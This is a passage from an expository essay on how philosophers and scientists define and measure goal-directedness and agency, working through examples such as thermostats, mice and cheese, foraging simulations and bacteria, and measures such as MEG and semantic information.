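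This explains well how behaviour can show an error that doesn't threaten survival, but it is less clear what the self-maintaining network adds. The infant's surprise, renewed search and later success are enough to identify the toy as the goal, and an engineer could build a robot that changed its method after a failure and moved on after a success. Barandiaran and Rama would deny that the robot had purposes of its own, because its failures would not endanger an identity that its own activity sustains. But Corti's question applies here too. A habit needs repetition to survive, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to repeat it. An addiction can organise a whole life around itself, with each part supporting the others, and the addict could still be better off without it.

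The reply also doesn't fully deal with self-sacrifice. A sockeye salmon makes its spawning migration only once, so although it has practised swimming and avoiding obstacles, it can't have acquired the migration as a habit by repeating it. Its death also ends its network of habits along with its body. The account works better for a soldier who dies for his comrades, because years of training and friendship can explain why the act fits the person he has become, but the act still expresses his identity without maintaining it.

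### Goals as tools for prediction

Levin and Resnik (2026) hold in *Mind Everywhere* that a goal exists wherever the methods of control theory, behavioural science and similar fields give good prediction and control. They therefore call a thermostat an agent with a goal, but a piece of granite has no goal because it lacks persistence and plasticity. In their view, an agent need not be alive or achieve its goal. A human embryo, for example, has the goal of forming a child even if it dies early in the pregnancy.

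This is close to what philosophers call the intentional stance, and one objection is that it makes goals depend on the observer. A householder predicts the heater's behaviour from the target temperature, while an electrician can predict it from the circuit. Levin and Resnik reply that a lower-level description is always available, even for a human brain, so having one doesn't count against a system having a goal. The test is whether the higher-level description adds something. It does for a thermostat, because anyone who knows that the dial sets the target can change the outcome without understanding the circuit.

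They also propose judging whether experimenters have found the right level by how large a result they get relative to their input. In one of their examples, a 24-hour treatment led a frog's leg to regrow over the next year and a half, without anyone directing the individual cells. But systems without goals can also produce a large result from a small input. A music box plays a complicated tune when someone presses its button, but if the drum jams, the box can't play the tune another way.

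Levin and Resnik's better evidence comes from experiments that disturb the system. Barium destroys a planarian's head, but the worm soon regrows one that tolerates barium by changing the activity of a small number of its genes. Newts with extra copies of their chromosomes have much larger cells than normal, but still form organs of the usual size and shape. Plasticity means reaching a normal result by an unusual route, so these findings support attributing goals to the cells in that sense, whether or not the cells have anything like a mind.

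In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne (2025) doubt that the idea of agency adds anything to existing explanations, because they think feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection already account for the behaviour it is meant to explain. Levin and Resnik accept that causal explanations that don't mention agency may be best for simple cases such as homeostasis, which fits awkwardly with calling a thermostat an agent. For more complex cases, they reply that mechanisms usually explain a result only after someone has found it, and that researchers looked for these results because they treated tissues as problem-solvers.

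### Facts and the word "goal"

Whether the idea of agency helps researchers make discoveries is a factual question, but a hard one to answer. To test this fairly, one could give two groups of researchers the same unfamiliar tissue, ask one group to treat it as pursuing goals and the other as a set of feedback mechanisms, and compare how well they predicted the tissue's response to new disturbances. Past successes are weaker evidence, because nobody knows what the same laboratories would have found with other ideas. Levin and Resnik themselves say that it takes decades to tell whether a framework is fruitful.

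Some of the other disagreements are also partly factual. Biologists can find out how much the members of a bee colony depend on one another, and psychologists can study whether losing one habit weakens the rest. If habits turned out to be mostly independent, Barandiaran and Rama's network of habits would not exist in the form their argument requires.

The dispute about thermostats is mostly about the word "goal". Both sides agree that a thermostat corrects the temperature, that someone else sets its dial and that it can't repair itself. Barandiaran and Rama accept that an artefact can be goal-directed, and deny only that it has a purpose of its own. Levin and Resnik hold that goals belong only to what they call selves, which have memories and preferences that don't belong to any of their parts. One can therefore call a thermostat an agent and still accept the conclusion of the four-premise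 argument. The two sides do disagree about selves, because Levin and Resnik's description doesn't require a self to maintain its own body.

The case of the man assembled by lightning is similar. Everyone agrees that he has no ancestors and would die if his heart stopped. He has no goals yet if "goal" means what selection favoured, but he has many if it means what keeps him alive. A biologist asking why hearts exist has reason to prefer the first meaning, while a doctor treating the man would need the second.

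Neither the facts nor an agreed definition of "goal" would settle Corti's question. Two people could know every fact about a bacterium and agree to call survival its goal, but still disagree about whether its death would be a failure in any sense beyond not meeting that goal.

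## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

If a goal is a tool for prediction, an observer can test how well a particular goal predicts what a system does. Taking Dennett's intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted rationally on them. The main alternative is the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. On this predictive view of goals, an observer has good reason to attribute a goal when doing so predicts behaviour better than the alternatives do.

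One way of predicting behaviour can be better than another because it takes less effort, as well as because it is more accurate. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives the example of throwing a brick at someone. Anyone can predict that the person will duck, whereas a physicist would have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. The easy prediction will sometimes be wrong, but nobody could complete the physical calculation in time.

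### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal its actions serve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A device description of the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be a huge list of numbers, but the agent description, "it wants to win", is short.

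Let *M*(agent) be the probability that the agent hypothesis gives to the observed actions, and *M*(device) the probability that the device hypothesis gives to them. If the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered every rule that determined the next move from the last move and the kind of cell in front. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the odds strongly favoured a device.

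The result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed course for another looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, and then it looked like an agent. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. But giving all four moves equal probability would have predicted that path slightly better than either hypothesis, so the 92 per cent means only that the device hypothesis predicted the path less poorly than the agent hypothesis did.

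The result also depends on how the observer weighs simplicity. If the device hypothesis includes every possible program, some will contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner to the description, however complex the agent's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, but this can favour the agent hypothesis too much, because the calculation doesn't penalise agents for planning. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

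### As random as success allows

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares predictions based on a goal with a random guess instead of with a device.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. A policy gives the probability of each choice in each situation, and its expected utility is the average utility it achieves. A utility function alone doesn't predict what an imperfect agent will do, because an agent can be imperfect in many ways. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy with the highest entropy for each achievable expected utility, which is the policy that chooses as randomly as it can while still achieving that average. This assumes nothing about the agent beyond its level of success.

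The result is a family of policies that runs from the worst possible performance through random choice to the best possible. MEG uses whichever member *q* of the family best predicts the system:

MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log₂ *q*(choice | situation) − log₂(1/*n*) ) ].

*n* is the number of options, the sum covers the decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The second logarithm is the score of a random guess. Base 2 gives the answer in bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are about 0.69 times as large.

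In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell where it is. Let the cheese be worth 1 and an empty square 0. Each policy in the family goes to the cheese with some probability *q*. If the mouse actually goes there with probability *p*, the prediction scores

1 + *p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*),

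which is highest when *q* equals *p*.

| What the mouse does | Best *q* | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 bit |
| Goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.28 bits |
| Goes to the cheese half the time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0 | 1 bit |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because a preference about cheese doesn't help to predict it. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, since the position of the cheese determines what both do. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

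The family can also be written as *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*)), where *β* measures how strongly utility affects the choice. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and for the 80 per cent mouse the best *β* is about 1.39. If the observer decided that the cheese was worth 2, the best *β* would halve and the score would stay the same. This is useful because utility has no natural unit. If *β* were fixed, the mouse that always finds the cheese would seem more goal-directed merely because the observer had assigned the cheese a higher utility.

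In tasks with many steps, a computer can find the best *β* by raising it when the model policy earns less than the system and lowering it when the model policy earns more. The scores of independent decisions add up, so ten choices by the 80 per cent mouse score 2.8 bits, more than one choice by a perfect mouse. The total therefore measures the amount of evidence for the goal, not how reliably the system pursues it.

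### When nobody knows the goal

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can calculate MEG for a class of candidate functions and take the highest score. The class might include every utility function that depends only on a chosen target variable, such as where the mouse ends up.

This method can't reliably separate ends from means. Suppose a woman is saving for a boat, and her bank balance is the only route by which her choices affect whether she gets it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases her score for the balance must be at least as high as her score for the boat. They point out that an observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without looking far into the future. But the observer can't tell from the score that she would lose interest in the money if someone gave her a boat.

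The measure was tested on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the edge. In the first experiment, the agent's actions were made more and more random. Its goal-directedness score for the intended reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero. When a small neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

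The second experiment used agents that acted perfectly but had increasingly large goal areas. The score for the actual reward was 37.8 with one goal square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies succeed at it. The neural network's scores stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming only at those. The goal that best predicted its behaviour was therefore narrower than the one it had been given. With one goal square, the network's score was 34.3, lower than the score for the actual reward, so the search can fail to find the best goal.

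To do the calculation, the observer has to find out what other policies would have achieved in the same environment, which takes more than watching the system. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become too slow in large environments. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different places.

The choice of target variables matters even more. If the observer counts a system's own actions as the target, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. If the observer leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be far too low. The cat at the empty mousehole would score zero for catching a mouse, because nothing it does can affect whether it catches one. A score of zero therefore means only that the behaviour provides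 no evidence of the goal, which the system may still have.

### Scoring the marble

An observer can also apply MEG to the marble in a bowl. Suppose someone releases the marble to the left or right of the bottom with equal probability. The observer treats the marble's first movement, left or right, as a decision and assigns a utility of 1 if it brings the marble closer to the bottom. The marble always moves closer, so it scores 1 bit, the same as the perfect mouse.

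If the observer instead treats the movement as part of the environment, the marble makes no decisions and there is nothing to score, even though it behaves the same way under both descriptions. MEG calculates what follows from a hypothesised list of decisions, but doesn't test whether that list is correct.

The marble also scores well because the goal-based prediction is compared with a random guess, which predicts marbles very badly. Dennett's criterion includes the physical stance among the alternatives. The equation for a marble in syrup gives its position at every moment, whereas "it wants to reach the bottom" gives only a direction, so the goal adds nothing. The comparison between agents and devices follows Dennett more closely here, but it requires deciding which devices to include and how to weigh them.

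### Frames of reference

The marble illustrates a general claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a set of choices, called a reference frame. The paper splits Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions and argues that each one depends on a choice by the observer.

The observer has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. For example, MacDermott and colleagues show that an earlier algorithm finds an agent in one model of the mouse and the cheese but not in another with essentially the same content.

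The other two conditions concern goals and adaptation. One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if adaptation means any change in output, but not if it requires the rule itself to change.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and offer no formal proof. Their examples show that an observer has to make choices, but not that those choices are arbitrary, as they claim. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A suitcase on a moving train is at rest for a passenger and moving for someone on the platform, but each can work out the other's answer from the speed of the train. Nobody has a similar rule for converting judgements of agency from one frame to another, so the comparison with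 physics is incomplete. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame but mention predictive power as one possible principle. By that principle some frames are better than others, since an observer who leaves out a blind man's cane will have trouble predicting where he stops at a kerb.

### Which cheese the mouse wants

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze without cheese. They say the mouse would count as directed at cheese whatever it did, because every strategy is equally good. This objection fails against MEG, which gives the mouse a score of zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that all behaviours are still equally goal-directed, since zero is the highest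 score available. That is true only in the sense that MEG counts none of them as goal-directed.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or anything yellow. If the cheese is the only food and the only yellow object in every trial, all these goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. A trial with a yellow sponge would distinguish a desire for food from a desire for anything yellow, but an observer can't list every alternative in advance. Competition adds another difficulty. When two mice race for the cheese, the best move for each may depend on what the other will do, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

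These problems limit what a score can establish, but two observers who choose the same decisions, environment and utility function will still calculate the same score for the same mouse. A low score can also show that a proposed goal predicts the mouse's behaviour badly.

### Patterns and their descriptions

Dennett also replies to the charge that goals exist only in the observer's mind. He describes a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, except that a few dots have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. A random picture has no description shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if such a description exists, even if nobody has thought of it, so people don't create a pattern by describing it.

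This standard helps with a result that might otherwise seem to make goals meaningless. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that every deterministic behaviour is the single best behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. One can always say that the system believes any other behaviour would end its chance of success. Being optimal for some goal therefore can't distinguish agents from anything else.

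But the trivial attribution repeats the behaviour, so it is no shorter than a full record of it. "It wants to win at Go" is short and also helps to predict moves in new positions. McGregor and colleagues agree that the trivial attribution is unlikely to be useful, though their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another. They also regard the intentional stance as an optional perspective, so the claim that the pattern is real comes from Dennett's argument and not from their mathematics.

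Their framework also shows that behaviour doesn't reveal goals and beliefs separately. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. MEG avoids this ambiguity by calculating how well each policy would do in the actual environment, which amounts to assuming that the system's beliefs are correct. A mouse that always goes left because it wrongly expects cheese there therefore scores zero, however much it wants the cheese.

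The same behaviour can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently. Both predict her well overall, but they disagree in some important cases, and each treats their own failures as noise. He holds that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on the length of the shortest program that could read the pattern off the physical system. Someone could claim that a rock was playing chess by inventing a code that assigned a move to each of its states, but the test would count against this claim because the code would have to contain the whole game.

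The marble's behaviour is a real pattern by Dennett's test, because "it rolls to the bottom" describes it briefly and accurately. Whether this pattern counts as a goal depends on what else the definition requires.

### Storage and survival

Suppose two torpedoes follow the same path to a ship. One has its own sonar and steering computer, while the other receives every steering command through a wire from a submarine. A measure of goal-directedness based only on movement would give both the same score, although the second torpedo contains no record of its target.

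Finding out where a system stores its target requires examining more than its path. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs and acting optimally on them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of internal states, partly because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

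Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such probes will find goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and the classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms to be recognised. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because sorting points is hardly pursuing a goal and another kind of probe might have succeeded.

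A behavioural score also doesn't measure whether the system maintains itself. To apply the survival-based definition of goal-directedness that López-Díaz and Gershenson use, one would have to track how a system's parts decay and get replaced, usually over a much longer time than it takes to reach a target. A small robot could climb towards a lamp by running and tumbling exactly as *E. coli* climbs towards sugar. If their choices and utilities matched, the two would get the same score, even though the bacterium builds its own motors and the robot needs an engineer to change its battery every evening. The robot's score for a climb would be the same even if nobody changed the battery afterwards.

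## Testing for directedness by intervention

Cutting the wire from the submarine would distinguish the two torpedoes that get the same behavioural score. The one with its own sonar would still turn towards the ship, but the one guided through the wire could no longer respond when the ship changed course.

Intervention can also show whether a system uses the information it contains. Suppose a bird's brain state matches the place where it buried some nuts, and the bird later digs them up. It may have remembered the place or smelled the nuts. If someone moves the nuts overnight, a bird that relies on memory will dig in the old place and a bird that relies on smell will dig in the new one.

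*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports a similar difference in neural-network agents that learned to forage in a simulated world. The agents were also trained to predict their own position. When they were trained without this task, their position was much harder to decode from their network activity, but they moved in much the same way, so they apparently didn't need the missing information for that movement. Agents without recurrent memory, which carries activity from one moment to the next, got stuck in small loops and survived for much less time.

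Removing a memory changes how a system works as well as what it knows. A more selective test leaves the memory in place and changes only whether it matches the world.

### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, build a measure on this idea. Ordinary information theory counts every correlation between a system and its environment, whether or not it affects the system. They call this syntactic information. Semantic information is the part the system needs to keep existing.

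To apply the measure, a researcher divides the world into a system *X* and an environment *Y*, chooses a timescale *τ*, and specifies the probability of each combination of initial states of *X* and *Y*. The researcher also specifies a viability function *V*, which gives the system's degree of existence at time *τ*. The syntactic information is the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) between the initial states.

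The intervention replaces the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) with the product *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). One can picture this as taking many copies of the system, each in its own surroundings, and shuffling which copy goes where. The systems are the same as before and so are the surroundings, but knowing one no longer helps to predict the other. Both the original and the shuffled pairs then run forward to time *τ* under the same dynamics. The value of the information is the viability lost by shuffling:

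Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. If someone swaps rocks between fields, about as many will crumble to dust within a year as if they had stayed where they were, so the information has almost no value. A hurricane needs a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere, but if someone moves it to another place that has both, it is about as likely to exist an hour later as if it had stayed, so its information has little value too. A bird that remembers where it stored food in one forest can't find that food if it is moved to another, and it is more likely to die within a year.

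The hurricane is as precarious as a candle flame, so the test distinguishes systems that use information to keep existing from systems that are only precarious.

### One useful bit and one useless bit

Suppose food lies in one of two places with equal probability, and a system remembers which. It survives if it goes to the right place and has a 20 per cent chance of surviving if it goes to the wrong one. Let viability be the probability of survival. With its memory intact, the system always survives. After scrambling, the memory is right half the time, and the probability of survival is

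½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6.

The value of the information is therefore 0.4.

Suppose the system also stores whether a distant pebble is black or white, which makes no difference to its survival. It then has 2 bits of information about its environment, and scrambling both still lowers survival to 0.6. To find out which bit matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use partial scrambling. They sort the states of the environment into groups and let the system's initial state depend only on the group.

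| What the system still has information about | Bits left | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Food and pebble | 2 | 1 |
| Food only | 1 | 1 |
| Pebble only | 1 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.6 |

The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits that such scrambling can leave without changing viability, in this case 1 bit. Semantic efficiency is this amount divided by the total, so the efficiency here is one half. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own version, the system has 1,000 useless bits besides the one about food, so its efficiency is about 0.1%.

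Information can have a negative value even when its amount is positive. If the system always went to the place without food, it would survive 20 per cent of the time. Scrambling would raise this to 60 per cent, so the information would have a value of −0.4, but the amount would still be 1 bit, because that bit affects survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. A behavioural score gave the same result for the mouse that always avoided cheese and the mouse that always found it, but the value of information would distinguish them if cheese helped a mouse to survive.

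Efficiency doesn't measure accuracy either. A memory of the food's position that was right nine times out of ten would carry about 0.53 bits and give a 92 per cent chance of survival. All of that information would matter, so its efficiency would be 1.

A system may also have more information about the food than it needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent that starts in the middle of five places in a row, with the roughly 2.32 bits of information needed to identify which one contains food. But the agent can eat any food within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. Only 1.37 of the bits are semantic, which gives an efficiency of about 0.6.

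Information can be useful even when losing it does no harm. If a bird remembers two stores of food and either is enough for the winter, scrambling its memory of one does no harm, but scrambling its memory of both may kill it. An experimenter who scrambled only one memory might wrongly conclude that the bird had no use for it.

These examples concern information that a system has at the start, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call stored semantic information. A bacterium depends on information that it keeps acquiring. It loses little when moved to a new dish, because its record of the past few seconds soon updates and it can climb the new gradient. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this kind observed semantic information. To test for it, they scramble the environment's effect on the system at each step but leave the system's effect on the environment alone. They measure the incoming information by transfer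 entropy, the number of bits that the environment's present state provides about the system's next state, given the system's present state.

### Whether viability has to mean survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use a different viability function, the negative of the system's entropy. Very few arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a bacterium whose atoms could be in almost any arrangement is probably dead. But they acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be outside its viable region. A frozen corpse, for example, also stays in a narrow range of states. Using the probability of survival avoids this problem but requires specifying which states count as alive, which is extremely hard even for *E. coli*.

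Either choice misses behaviour that is directed at something other than the system's own existence. If someone scrambled the receptor signals of an *E. coli* climbing a gradient of methyl-aspartate, the bacterium would stop climbing but be no more likely to starve. By this measure, those signals contain no semantic information. Scrambling a thermostat's readings would likewise ruin its control of the room's temperature without harming the thermostat.

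A researcher could replace viability with the probability of reaching a chosen target. The same procedure would measure how much the system relies on information to reach that target, and the thermostat would score highly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use viability because they want to avoid goals that come from the researcher. They admit that the researcher also chooses the viability function, but it might be possible to derive one from the system's attractors.

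Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, instead describe the function as arising from the system's own dynamics. Each description is partly right, because a cell's chemistry determines when it will die, but the researcher chooses to measure death. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) keeps the scrambling but compares the system's whole future course with and without it. Information then counts if it changes what happens, whether or not it helps anything survive. This measures influence, which is different from directedness, since a coin toss can decide a battle without being directed at victory.

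### Foragers with noisy sensors

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager. The forager moves in a straight line at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. When it detects food within a distance *R*, it turns towards the food and keeps that heading until it has eaten. It can collect any food within a smaller distance *r*. When its fuel runs out, it dies.

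Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to its heading, equally likely to be any angle up to *η* times 180 degrees either way. Each detection then supplies log₂(1/*η*) bits. They tried 200 levels of noise, with 10,000 runs at each, and measured viability by the average lifetime. Small errors hardly shortened the forager's life, but beyond a certain level of noise its lifetime fell steeply.

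The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that is slightly off course still passes close enough to collect the food, and it starts to miss only when the error can exceed arcsin(*r*/*R*). If its detection range *R* is twice its collection range *r*, this angle is 30 degrees and the threshold is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A sensor accurate to within one degree would supply about 7.5 bits, and most of the extra information would be wasted. The threshold didn't depend on the forager's speed or on how fast it burned fuel, and it was the same for three other ways of searching, including a random walk.

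None of these extra bits is completely useless, because a forager slightly off course travels a little farther and burns a little more fuel. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, so it would count nearly all of the information as semantic. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which simulates a bacterium following a chemical gradient, avoids this by counting only the smallest amount of information that keeps viability within a chosen percentage of its maximum.

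The richness of the environment matters too. If a forager's sensor is useless, it finds food only by chance, and its average lifetime in the model is

(time its starting fuel would last) / (1 − *v*/*v*\*),

where *v* is its speed and *v*\* is the speed at which chance finds replace fuel as fast as the forager burns it. At half that speed, it lives twice as long as its starting fuel would last. As *v* approaches *v*\*, its lifetime grows without limit, so even a perfect sensor would add little over any ordinary timescale. If scrambling causes no loss, the system may simply be living somewhere with plenty of food.

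Bartlett and colleagues report that similar thresholds appeared in later models of oscillator networks and of Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose living things help regulate its temperature. They also describe possible experiments with synthetic cells and self-copying molecules, but the applications they report are simulations, in which a researcher can add noise to a sensor without changing anything else.

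### Moving an entity to another place

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a simpler test, mostly as a thought experiment. They imagine moving a biological entity to a random place in its normal environment, meaning the conditions and components it usually interacts with. If it can maintain itself and reproduce for a time, it is a candidate for goal-directedness. If it needs a particular position in a larger system to do so, any goal more plausibly belongs to that system.

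| Entity | After the move | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell doesn't copy it or repair it | No |
| Human chromosome | The cell can copy it anywhere in the nucleus, but not outside | Only within the nucleus |
| Cell | Many survive for a time, and some divide | Often |
| Organ | It usually dies unless a surgeon reconnects it | Rarely |
| Organism | It usually survives and can reproduce | Usually |
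| Insect colony | Many thrive, as honeybees do when beekeepers move the hive | Often |

These categories have exceptions. A long motor neuron can't survive for long by itself. Tissue usually needs a blood supply, so surgeons have to place skin grafts carefully, though grafts in planarians are more successful.

Retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that can be copied into other parts of the genome, show how much the test result depends on the environment. Some encode the proteins needed for copying and pass the test inside a cell, while others pass only if the cell already contains those proteins.

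Passing the test doesn't show that something has a goal. Bourrat and Barron leave that open because they don't want to settle whether a goal has to be represented. They also treat the usefulness of an explanation in terms of goals as a separate question. Such an explanation is useful even for a heart, which fails the relocation test. A full account of how a heart works would fill a book, but it is often enough to know that the heart is for pumping blood.

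Such shortcuts can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her. If Bourrat and Barron are right, the success in prediction and control that Levin and Resnik look for may show only that "goal" is a convenient word.

### Six steps for testing closure

Relocation shows whether an entity can manage without a particular place in a larger system, but not which of its parts keep one another in existence. López-Díaz and Gershenson, whose partial order separated autonomy from agency, propose a more detailed test for closure of constraints. It has six steps:

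1. State what behaviour needs explaining, over what time, and where the system's boundary is.
2. Separate the lasting structures, or constraints, from the faster processes they guide.
3. Draw a graph of which parts produce, maintain, repair or modify which others, including anything supplied from outside.
4. Disturb each constraint and check whether the behaviour changes as the graph predicts.
5. Interrupt a constraint and check whether the system itself restores, replaces or bypasses it.
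6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries, timescales and ways of dividing the system into parts.

In the graph of the imaginary compartment, arrows would run both ways between the membrane and the enzyme. Destroying some of the enzyme molecules would test the fifth step, because new ones should form from the fragments inside the compartment. The glass dish would appear as an outside supply.

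López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a Semantic Closure Index, which concerns the parts that connect signals to their effects. They call such parts interpreters. In *E. coli*, the protein CheY could count as one, because it connects the activity of the receptors to the motors. The index is

SCI = Σ *Wᵢaᵢbᵢ* / Σ *Wᵢ*.

The weight *Wᵢ* measures how much the system's viability depends on interpreter *i*. *aᵢ* is 1 if processes inside the system produce or maintain the interpreter, and *bᵢ* is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and action. Each of these two values is 0 otherwise.

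Suppose an artificial cell has a food sensor with a weight of 2 and two other interpreters, each with a weight of 1. All three work, but the experimenters supply the food sensor and the cell makes the other two, so its index is 2/4, or 0.5. A robot that moves towards a lamp exactly as *E. coli* moves towards sugar would score 0 if engineers made and maintained all its interpreters. The bacterium should score close to 1, although the robot and the bacterium would get the same behavioural score for their movements.

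A cell that made nine of ten equally weighted interpreters would have an average score of 0.9, even if it died without the tenth. Because an average can hide this dependence, López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest reporting the evidence for each constraint separately, as a number between 0 and 1. The evidence covers whether the constraint matters to the behaviour, whether the system regenerates it, and whether it comes from outside.

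A high index would show that a system makes its own interpreters, but not that it anticipates anything. The proposed test for anticipation adds two measurements: how much the system's internal variables improve predictions of its future viability, and how much disrupting those variables impairs behaviour that will help it survive. Both are needed, because better prediction alone might reflect correlation, and impairment alone might reflect ordinary feedback.

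Most of this programme is still a proposal. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest six measures and describe only one as tested, in separate work on whether a system keeps producing new kinds of behaviour. They expect a low closure index for self-reproducing polymer vesicles, which chemists have made, because reproduction alone doesn't give a vesicle interpreters of its own. For the slime mould *Physarum*, they suggest disturbing its calcium oscillations while leaving the chemical gradients in place. They present the expected results as hypotheses, and say that their measures would be too permissive if they classed the vesicles as strongly agentive.

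### Interpreting a failure

If the food-storing bird is moved to another forest and dies, the first two tests lead to opposite conclusions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would take its death as evidence that it was using information, while Bourrat and Barron would count it against the bird being a candidate. Bourrat and Barron could reply that the bird needs only food, not a fixed position in the forest, and that it would have survived a move in spring.

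But a bird and an organ can both die after being moved, so death alone doesn't show whether the move made stored information useless or cut off a necessary supply. A further intervention could distinguish the two. If the experimenters hid food in the new forest where the bird expected it, the bird should recover, whereas a disconnected kidney would need new blood vessels.

The test's result can also depend on the timescale and on where the system's boundary is drawn. The bird would show no loss an hour after the move, because it would not yet have starved. If the system includes the stored food as well as the bird, the match between them is inside the system, so scrambling the system's relation to its environment leaves that match intact.

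The choice of normal environment can matter just as much. Miniature organs grown in a laboratory seem to pass the test, since they grow and survive outside a body. Bourrat and Barron reply that the organs would die if placed at random in the laboratory. A researcher who treated the inside of the incubator as the normal environment might still conclude that they pass. Bourrat and Barron accept that the choice is partly arbitrary and know of no general solution.

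The hurricane's low score also depends on which surroundings the researcher includes. Suppose the researcher studied masses of air in general, including calm air over land, and defined viability as the chance of being a hurricane a day later. Shuffling would then put some hurricanes over land, where they would weaken, so the information would seem more valuable.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and initial distribution that give the largest amount or value of semantic information. This would make the choice depend less on the researcher, and they hope the method could detect agents automatically. But they leave open which quantity to maximise, and different quantities might identify different systems.

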